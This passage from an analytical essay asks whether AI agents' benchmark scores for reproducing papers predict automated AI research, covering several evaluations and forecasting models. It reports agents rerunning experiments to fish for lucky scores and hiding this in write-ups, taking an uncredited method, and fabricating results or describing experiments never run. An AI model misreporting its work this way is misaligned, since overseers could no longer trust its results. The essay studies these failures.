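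Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, with and without the papers' titles and authors. Both agents scored 100% with those details. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have been recalling or looking up some of the answers when they could identify the papers. But Codex also failed to produce an answer for 16.7% of the anonymised tasks, compared with none before, so removing the details may have made some of the code harder to run.

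Comparing papers from before and after a model's training cutoff is a more direct test. On the researchers' own tasks, Claude Code scored 93.3% on older papers and 96.2% on newer ones, and Codex scored about 63% on both. Kohler and colleagues found no significant difference either, though they compared only five papers from each period.

These results are less reassuring for machine learning. Alizadeh's agents already had the code, so remembering it would have helped them little. Kohler's agents wrote in Python, but none of the original papers' code was in Python, so they would have had to translate any code they remembered. Machine learning researchers mostly use Python, so an agent could repeat remembered code almost word for word.

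Keeping a new test secret can protect it from contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of cryptographically secure environments for testing AI models. But a model may already have trained on any paper that is online, so a reproduction benchmark also needs papers newer than the models it tests.

### The minimum design for a fair comparison

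A study that wants to divide an agent's rate by a human rate would have to do at least the following:

1. Draw papers at random from a stated pool, all published after the newest model's training data end.
2. Give people and agents the same materials, target result and tolerance, and fix these before anyone starts.
3. Allow both sides the same hours, computing and number of attempts, and save their work at several points to see whether the ranking changes.
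4. Have at least two experts work separately on each paper, and run each agent at least twice.
5. Hide from the graders who made each attempt, and have people grade enough failures to measure the judge's mistaken passes.
6. Add a few tasks that are known to be impossible, to see who notices.

The study must also specify the tools the agent and the human experts used. GPT-5.4 completed 51% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another, so a score obtained with a poor scaffold is weak evidence of the model's ability. The study must likewise report whether the experts used coding agents, since an expert with one is not comparable to an expert without one. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a large exercise that compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams.

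Suppose such a study covers 60 machine learning papers and counts one attempt per side, with these results:

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert succeeded | 14 | 16 |
| Expert failed | 4 | 26 |

The expert reproduced 50% of the papers and the agent 30%, so the agent reproduced 60% as many as the expert on these papers under these limits. Together they reproduced 34 of the 60 papers, so at least 57% could be reproduced. The agent's 18 papers are therefore at most 53% of the reproducible ones. The expert alone reproduced 16 papers, and the agent alone reproduced 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

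Testing people and agents on the same papers also saves work. With this much overlap between their results, the study would need about 60 papers for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With separate sets, it would need about 90 papers for each side.

The human work would still be expensive. If two experts each spent 40 hours on each of 60 papers, the work would take 4,800 hours and cost $288,000 at $60 an hour. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a social science project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 papers, more than three people per paper.

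Some of the budget should go to the 26 papers that neither humans nor agents reproduced. The organisers would have to ask the papers' authors for code and trace each failure, because the causes determine whether the highest achievable score is close to 57% or 100%.

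## Whether skill at reproducing papers carries over to original research

Even a perfectly fair comparison with people would show only how well agents reproduce papers. Getting from there to original research takes three premises:

1. Original research requires the skills that reproduction uses.
2. An agent that reproduces papers well has those skills.
3. Anything else that research requires is minor, or AI systems will soon be able to do it.

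### The case for each premise

Research and reproduction clearly overlap. Inventing the lottery required the bird team to write and debug code, run it and compare the results, which a reproducer also has to do. Falck and colleagues add that filling the gaps in a paper resembles open-ended research.

Reproducing a paper requires working out what other people did, which original research mostly doesn't. An agent could therefore be better at original research than its reproduction score suggests, especially if it failed because the papers left out details.

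Reproductions are hard to fake because the judge checks the runs behind the numbers, and this is the best reason to think that a good reproducer has research skills. The main objection is that the agent has a known target. If its first version of the lottery scores 89.0% and the paper reports 91.4%, the agent can tell that something is missing and keep looking. With the same score, the inventors would have had only the 88.1% from ordinary training for comparison. They would have had to decide whether they had a bug, a weak idea or a lucky run, and whether the lottery was worth another month. Some benchmarks hide the published result, but the agent still knows that someone tried the idea and thought it worth publishing.

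There is a case that an agent able to reproduce papers needs little else to do original research. Of the four stages of research that Chan and colleagues list, reproduction involves running experiments, much of the work of designing them and some of the analysis. If a person supplies the question, an agent could try many approaches and keep the one that works best. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, add that a failure is evidence only about one model on one date, and that since 2019 newer models have been overcoming such limits within months.

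The opposing case is that choosing a question and judging when the evidence answers it are harder skills to test and train, because there is no published answer to check against.

A simple model shows how much depends on the premise that little else remains. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent picks a promising approach, carries it out properly and draws the right conclusion:

P(success) = P(approach) × P(execution) × P(conclusion)

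If the three chances are 20%, 50% and 50%, the agent succeeds in 5% of projects. Raising the chance of successful execution from 50% to 100% would only increase this to 10%. Reproduction scores mostly measure execution, so an agent could get a perfect score and still fail in 90% of projects.

### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested invention directly with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Two agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The technique had to beat a strong existing method.

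Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither agent had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 30 times RECLAIM's largest budget for one paper. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $6,000 per agent.

The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

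share = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times, and counted only the parts that fell within the rules, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from older techniques that the model already knew. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. (Sol's 15% is a share of one improvement, so it can't be compared with RECLAIM's 15%, which is a share of papers.)

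Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training and got higher scores by chance. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the bird paper, the best of ten identical runs will typically score about 0.46 points above the average, so a useless method would appear to help by that much.

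The transcripts show that both agents had recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate, but either way, people had to check every result.

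Before Epoch finished the write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, which made their task closer to reimplementing it from memory. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched SDPO's published score.

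Agents fell short in these extra runs even when they knew the method, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the 15% result. Some of the gap comes from poor execution, which reproduction benchmarks measure. InnovationEval therefore didn't test an agent that reproduces papers well but can't invent anything, which is the case that matters most for the argument.

It also compared the agents with a single published success. Other researchers have presumably tried to improve post-training and found nothing worth publishing. Without human attempts on the same budget, nobody knows whether a typical expert would reach 15% or 80% of SDPO's gain.

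### Shadow evaluations: two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the fixed metric as well. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer, and writes its own paper about it. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

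The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on controlling the personality traits a chatbot displays and one on detecting when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and $500 or $100 for GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Of the team's collaborators, 11 had predicted how the engineering would go, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

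The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. ICML turned down about 73% of its submissions in 2026, so the reasons for these rejections are more informative than the rejections themselves. The agent working on tables tested six statistics of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion a "huge leap".

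Most of the problems were failures of judgement:

- Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled the matter.
- The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five.
- AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research.
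- Both agents finished with about 60% of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

The agents went wrong in deciding which evidence would settle a hypothesis and what to do after a failure. The choice of question can't explain why they failed, because people supplied the questions. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas.

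Reproduction tests can detect part of this weakness, because agents can also stop too early on work that isn't open-ended. RECLAIM's agents left most of their budget unused, even though they knew which number they were supposed to reach.

The agents were more honest here than in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger claim. Subagents started by the main agent made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

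The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and the team published the reviews.

Other experts think a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all the same problems appeared, so the OpenClaw scaffold was probably not the main cause.

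### FrontierCS 2: beating the authors' code

The best evidence on the other side comes from *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. For 47 of the 48 tasks, they take the code released with a published computer science paper, delete the part that contains the paper's main contribution, and ask an agent to write something better. The papers cover areas such as databases, machine learning and security. The remaining task is an original code-breaking challenge.

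On most tasks, the agent must do better than the authors did. In one task, based on a method for generating video faster, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes, while keeping image quality within narrow limits. To pass, an agent must meet the threshold on every measure and every hidden test case. It has five hours and no internet access.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 71%). *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models had passed 26 each by early December. The 12 agents in the original paper all failed the same 16 tasks.

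Some failures were close to passing. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of the full, slow calculation, but it failed on image quality in two clips.

At least one agent also produced a good idea. One task involves looking up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which entry it was. In the original version, every reply includes a value for each group of entries, although the user needs only one. An agent running Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, a technique that some disk arrays use to recover lost data. According to Faisal, this shrank each lookup by 27%. Applying a method from one field to a problem in another is a common kind of research contribution. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only by reading the code, because saving a few bytes would also have been enough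 to pass.

A measurable objective makes this kind of research much easier. Suppose someone deleted the ticket rule from the bird team's program and left an empty function for choosing the next photograph. An agent would know where to make an improvement and that someone had already found one there. It could try different rules, keep whatever improved the score, and stop once it was comfortably ahead. It would not have to decide whether choosing photographs was worth studying or what would count as a good answer.

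In FrontierCS 2, the agent can submit a new version of its program at any time during its five hours, and the judge returns a score on development tests. At the end, the agent must choose one version, which the judge runs on tests the agent has not seen. Rerunning the same program and picking the luckiest score would therefore not help much.

InnovationEval had a measurable objective too, yet its agents made little progress. One likely reason is that they had to look for an improvement anywhere in the training process, while the FrontierCS 2 agents knew which files to change. Testing a training method also usually takes longer than measuring the speed of a program or the size of a message, and gives results that vary more by chance.

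The 58% is a limited comparison with people. The researchers wrote their code to support a paper, not to withstand a five-hour attempt to beat it, and another engineer with the same files might have beaten it too. Models may also have seen the deleted code in training. Reproducing it from memory would at best match its speed, which is not enough to pass, but would give them a good starting point.

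### Where the answer is harder to check

Agents can go far in mathematics when a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who recount this, also ran their own groups of agents on optimisation theory and physical science, without supplying any scientific ideas. The agents produced results faster than the two researchers could review them. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

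So agents can do original research. But the fluid-flow question was already famous, and Lean, a proof-checking language, could verify the proof. Machine learning experiments rarely have either advantage.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to the judgement that models lacked in the shadow evaluations. Sherburn gave models eight new problems typical of AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, which separates judgement from engineering skill. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

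The multiplier measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing, so someone who reaches the best expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

This result counts against the view that good judgement about experiments is still far off. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration. Both can be true because a small rise in score can save a lot of computing when extra experiments add little. A forecaster's estimate of how soon the remaining skills will arrive could therefore differ greatly depending on which measure they use.

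TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political science by comparing models with the published work of a leading researcher. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In machine learning, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research challenges that require agents to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the benchmark's target.

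The table compares what agents received in the main machine learning and computer science tests.

| Test | What people supplied | Feedback during the work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM, papers without code | The method and the target number | Distance from the target | 15% of papers |
| FrontierCS 2 | The program and the place to improve it | A score for every version | 58% of tasks |
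| TasteVal | The problem and a coding agent | Results of each experiment | Ahead of the best human experts |
| InnovationEval | A goal and a method to beat | Slow, noisy training results | 15% of the published gain |
| Shadow evaluations | The question | Reviews by AI tools | 2 out of 6 |

Agents do better at FrontierCS 2, which asks them to improve on published work, than at RECLAIM, which asks them to reproduce it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if original research were simply a harder form of reproduction. The gap is partly due to the choice of models, since RECLAIM did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini. Even so, quick and reliable feedback seems to matter at least as much as whether the work is new.

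### How often the evidence fails to support the claims

Original research has no published number to compare with, so a reader has to rely more on what the agent writes. RECLAIM's judge could reject about half of the agents' claims of success because it had the right answer to check them against. Studies of agent-written papers have found similar problems.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems specifications based on eight prize-winning ICML papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and an automated panel accepted 10 of the other 37. Three human experts then reviewed each of those 10. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews and did not consider any system's work reliably ready for publication.

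The 59% is a share of reviews rather than papers, and it covers only the ten manuscripts that had passed the automated panel. Nobody reran the experiments, so the figure depends on what reviewers could spot by reading. One of the systems never ran experiments at all, and most ran on older models, GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a more recent and much larger experiment, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People chose the topics and set the budgets, but the agents did the research, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The numbers in the agents' papers were mostly sound, and when other agents recalculated main results from the saved files, they confirmed every claim they tested.

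The agents' conclusions were much less reliable:

- Their journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of the papers submitted to it.
- Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A study that is too small can easily miss a real one.
- An agent turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion.

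Reproduction tests would miss most of these errors. A paper that concludes "the lottery has no effect" from two small runs may still report both accuracies correctly, so a rerun would confirm its numbers.

People make these mistakes too. When two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, they rated the agents' papers higher for matching claims to evidence and slightly lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

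The difference in new ideas was larger when the researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on a single subject, how models can keep learning without forgetting.

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

This comparison favours people, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which prefer papers that present something new. The agent studies had not gone through any such selection. Still, the agents mostly diagnosed problems in small test systems they had built themselves, without proposing solutions.

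The highest rate of unsupported work comes from the Into the Unknown test, in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that none of the papers met all the experts' requirements. Of the 135 papers, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, and several agents described experiments they had never run. The best agent used GPT-6 Astra, so old models can't fully explain these results.

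### The weakest premise

The claim that reproducing papers and doing original research require overlapping skills is well supported. Agents that had trouble implementing SDPO also had trouble improving on the existing method, and the shadow evaluations would have ended much sooner if the agents had not been able to run experiments. The claim that an agent good at reproducing papers has these skills is less certain, because having a known result to match helps an agent find its own mistakes. But the agents in the shadow evaluations managed the engineering without one.

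The weakest premise is that little of research remains once agents can reproduce papers. In the shadow evaluations, the agents completed the parts of research that most resemble reproduction but still did not answer the research questions. The 936-agent experiment is also evidence against the premise, because its conclusions were unreliable even though its numbers were reliable. The claim that agents will soon gain the missing skills is harder to reject, since TasteVal suggests that at least one of those skills has already improved quickly.

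The controlled evidence against the premise is also limited. InnovationEval tested one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two research questions in five runs, two of them pilots. The agents failed on all three. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of such questions would fail three in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is at least 5% for any *p* up to 63%. Three failures therefore don't rule out an agent that succeeds more than half the time. The reviewers' comments make such a high rate unlikely for the models tested, but none of those models was Opus 5.5, which did best on both FrontierCS 2 and TasteVal.

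## What the scores imply for forecasts of automated AI research

If much of research remains after agents have learned to reproduce papers, a forecaster has to estimate how long agents will take to learn the rest. Few forecasts use reproduction scores directly. Most start from related tests of research engineering, which raise the same problem because an agent can get a top score and still be unable to do a large part of the job.

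### From a test score to a date

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers how much a perfect score on two tests then in development would change their own work. In one test, an agent has to swap a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) for a different version, then retrain the model and measure its performance. In the other, it has to fix a bug in GPU code.

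Six of the eight people thought that an agent able to do one or both would speed up their work substantially, and some of their answers implied that it could do the work that fills half of their hours. One had spent at least a month implementing attention mechanisms from other people's papers, which is very similar to the tasks in reproduction benchmarks. Another thought the same skill would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two who expected the least automation also thought that an agent passing these tests would change little, because research depends on harder and more open-ended work.

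In 2024, all eight people expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and much less on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The sample was small, and agents could not yet do most of what the tests required.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a more elaborate timeline model. One version started from RE-Bench, the research engineering tasks on which experts overtook agents as the time budget grew. It extrapolated the agents' scores until they matched those of the best humans, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and the real job. For example, real projects involve much larger programs and often give no clear feedback.

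Suppose a forecaster expects agents to match experts on the benchmark in one year. She then adds six months for large programs, nine for work without feedback and twelve for running several projects at once. Her forecast is three and a quarter years, less than a third of which comes from the benchmark. If agents match experts on the benchmark six months early, her forecast becomes six months shorter, but if the three additions should be twice as long as she guessed, it becomes 27 months longer.

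Later models rely more on task length. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time to reach a target is:

time = *D* × log₂(target / current horizon)

Going from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, requires seven doublings. Assuming each doubling takes four months, the total is 28 months. Faster or slower doublings would change this estimate.

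| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 21 months |
| The same time | 28 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 38 months |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's newer model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the parameter probably can't be estimated precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined, and that forecasts should instead be based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output.

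The trend appears to have changed before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward with other curves. Three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, showed strong evidence of faster progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, apparently caused the acceleration.

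A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated models' time horizons from their benchmark scores and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast by 20 months if each doubling takes four months. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October 2026. But the internal tasks differ from the benchmark tasks in other ways besides messiness, so part of the gap may come from how each group measured task length.

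### What the laboratories' thresholds measure

AI companies set thresholds for their models' research ability that call for stronger precautions once crossed. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as one way to track progress towards these thresholds, but the companies now give more weight in their assessments to how fast research is moving.

Google's 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro compared the model's RE-Bench score with an alert level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a broader assessment of whether AI has accelerated AI R&D from end to end.

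The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined a "high" level as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way a model could reach the "critical" level was by allowing OpenAI to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Anthropic compares its progress with a doubling of speed, and its public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

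An estimate this rough can't settle whether the speed-up is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

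### Opposite conclusions from the human record

Human reproduction rates could make a forecaster expect automation sooner or later, depending on which part of the record seems important.

The argument for shorter timelines is that agents have a lower human success rate to match. Suppose an agent reproduces 15% of papers and its odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), double every six months. It would reach 90% in about 34 months, but if human experts manage only Raff's 63.5%, it would match them in about 20.

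Even if the two rates came from comparable papers, they would change only the forecast date at which agents match people at reproduction. In a model like the one for *AI 2027*, the time allowed for every other gap would stay the same.

Raff's rate is also too low a target for an automated researcher. He worked from the text of strangers' papers, while an engineer at an AI company can open a colleague's code, look at the logs and ask what a setting was for. Raff succeeded far more often when authors answered his questions. People inside a laboratory probably do at least that well with each other's results, so an agent that only matched Raff's overall rate would be well behind them.

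The argument for longer timelines is based on the reliability of papers rather than the performance of people. If many published results fail when someone tries to reproduce them, checking is a large and neglected part of research, and faster experiments will add more unchecked results.

Suppose a team tests 100 ideas a month, of which ten work. Its experiments give promising results for nine of those ten, but also for nine of the 90 that don't work. The team has time to check 20 promising results a month, so it can check all 18 and confirm nine improvements. Agents then let it test 1,000 ideas a month. It now has 180 promising results, half of them false, but can still check only 20. It confirms about ten improvements a month, one more than before.

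Failures that agents report need checking too. One of Owen's interviewees asked whether, if an agent reported that a new design had failed, anyone would be "willing to assume that architecture doesn't work" when the agent might have made a mistake. Agents' own reports are unreliable, since about half of the successes that RECLAIM's agents claimed did not hold up.

Human research has advanced rapidly despite irreproducible papers. Machine learning made great progress during the years in which Raff failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers he tried. Researchers don't need to verify the whole literature, because they try the ideas that seem useful and drop the ones that don't work. A false result in a paper nobody builds on therefore does little harm.

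AI companies can avoid much of the problem because they rely mainly on internal results and can consult the code and the people who wrote it. They also retest an improvement whenever they use it in a larger model. Agents can also do some of the checking. Experts reviewed findings from AuditOwl, the system that compares papers with their code, and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect.

These replies show that a low reproduction rate for published papers needn't slow an AI company down. They are less convincing about results from the company's own agents, which are far more numerous than colleagues' results and often come with overstated conclusions. The case for longer timelines therefore depends on how much of its time a team spends checking agents' work, which the human reproduction rate doesn't measure.

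### How far a high score should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call automation "near" if AI systems will fully automate AI R&D within three years. Then:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if automation is near) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that automation is near, and an agent then reproduces nearly all the benchmark papers that people can reproduce. She would put the probability of this result at 95% if automation is near. If it is far off, she would still put it at 80%, because agents have been improving quickly at coding and running experiments anyway. Multiplying her initial odds of 0.25 by 0.95/0.80 gives odds of about 0.30, so her estimate rises from 20% to 23%.

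| Result (all probabilities invented) | Chance of it if automation is near | Chance of it if not | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reproduction score | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Low reproduction score | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Success on a test of complete, original research | 60% | 10% | 60% |

A low score would be more informative than a high one. If the best agents still couldn't reproduce sound papers in a fair test, they would lack a skill that research requires, and full automation within three years would be hard to believe.

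Forecasters should argue about the 80%, the chance of a high score if automation is not near. Someone who thinks little of research remains once agents can run experiments might put that chance at 20%, and the same result would then raise their estimate that automation is near to 54%. The experiments on original research support a figure nearer 80%. In the shadow evaluations, agents did all the engineering but failed at the research, and Owen and Bye answered "no" when they asked whether AI can automate AI R&D yet.

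More benchmarks of the same kind don't add much evidence. If she counted high scores on five reproduction benchmarks as independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by 1.19 five times and end up at 37%. But an agent that does well on one will probably do well on the others for the same reasons, so most of that rise would be double counting.

### What faster experiments do to a whole project

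Even if agents take over most of the work, the rest can limit how much faster a project gets done. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and running experiments and two for checking the results. If agents make the first part ten times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8, so the team finishes about 3.6 times as fast.

The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

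speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that gets faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets. With *f* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The share of time spent on checking matters more than any further improvement in the agents.

| Share of the original time spent on checking | Speed-up if the rest is ten times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
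|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

In the ten-week example, checking grows from 20% to 71% of the team's time. If agents' results need twice as much checking as people's, the project takes 4.8 weeks and the speed-up falls to 2.1. If they need 4.6 times as much, there is no speed-up. If tools instead halved the checking time, the speed-up would rise to 5.6.

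The same formula limits the speedup implied by the answers in Owen's interviews. An agent that did the work filling half of a researcher's hours could at most double that person's speed, and one that did 60% could multiply it by at most 2.5. One interviewee doubted that the gain would be even this large, because writing the code yourself helps you understand a new method and later find out what went wrong.

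Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same project, only faster. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes easier. For example, they might run ten random seeds instead of three, which is more useful but not three times as useful. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to allow for such changes (Kwa 2026). Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure in several standard economic models and estimated with each that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

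That result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write two lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### Measuring the speed of research directly

Forecasters no longer have to rely on benchmarks alone. AI companies have begun to publish evidence about their own research, though their results differ.

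In its October report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article by the news site Decrypt, reports that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and more investment in its organisation. The article also reports that AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

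A few weeks later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing the work alone. AI could be helping in this way without having sped up the whole process by October, and it may have become more useful since then. Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, so it is weak evidence about the size of any speed-up.

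The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

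Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

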